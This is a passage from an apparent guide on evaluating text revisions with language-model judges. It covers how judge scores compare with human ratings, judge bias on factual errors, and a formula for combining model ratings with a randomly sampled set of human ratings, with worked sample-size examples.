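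Comparing a judge with the average of several people's scores can make it look better than it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between a judge's coverage scores and the average of three people's scores, and correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 between pairs of people. The judge's correlation is almost as high as those between people, but an average should be easier to match because it is less noisy than one person's scores.

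Agreement between several language-model judges is weak evidence too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three language models agreed with one another far more than three human raters did, and it warns against directly replacing people with such judges. Measured agreement between the human raters was low partly because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale. All three still ranked the systems in the same order.

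Language models also miss factual errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) created realistic errors based on newspaper corrections in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, and GPT-5.4 located them with an F1 of only 52%. In the hotel study, GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. However, o3-mini passed the attention check that most crowd workers failed, so it may be best to use models for obvious errors and experts for subtle ones.

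A judge that passes a replacement test on ordinary texts may still be unsafe to optimise against. If a tool has used the judge's scores to improve its revisions, the team needs to repeat the test on those revisions, preferably with a judge that wasn't used to produce them.

#### Combining a judge with readers

A team doesn't have to choose between people and a language model. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the model rate every text and people rate a random sample. In the simplest case, the estimate is:

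- estimate = model's average over all texts + average of (human rating − model's rating) over the sample

Suppose a judge prefers the revision in 62% of all pairs. In the random sample, the judge prefers it in 63% of pairs, while readers prefer it in 56%. The judge's figure for the sample is 7 points too high, so subtracting 7 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%. The correction works even if the judge is biased, as long as the team chooses the sample at random.

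The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. If N is the number of texts the model rates and n* is the number of human ratings needed without the model, then:

- human ratings needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

In Kim's example, a study that would normally need 200 human ratings needs only 65 human ratings when it also has 2,000 ratings from a model and an R² of 0.70.

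The saving is much smaller with a weak judge. Suppose the audit would need 780 human comparisons without the judge, and the judge rates 7,800 pairs. If the judge agrees with readers on 70% of pairs, and the judge and readers each choose the revision about half the time, R² is only 0.16 and the team needs about 670 human comparisons. With 90% agreement, R² is 0.64 and the number falls to 300. The team can estimate R² from a small pilot before deciding how many readers to hire.
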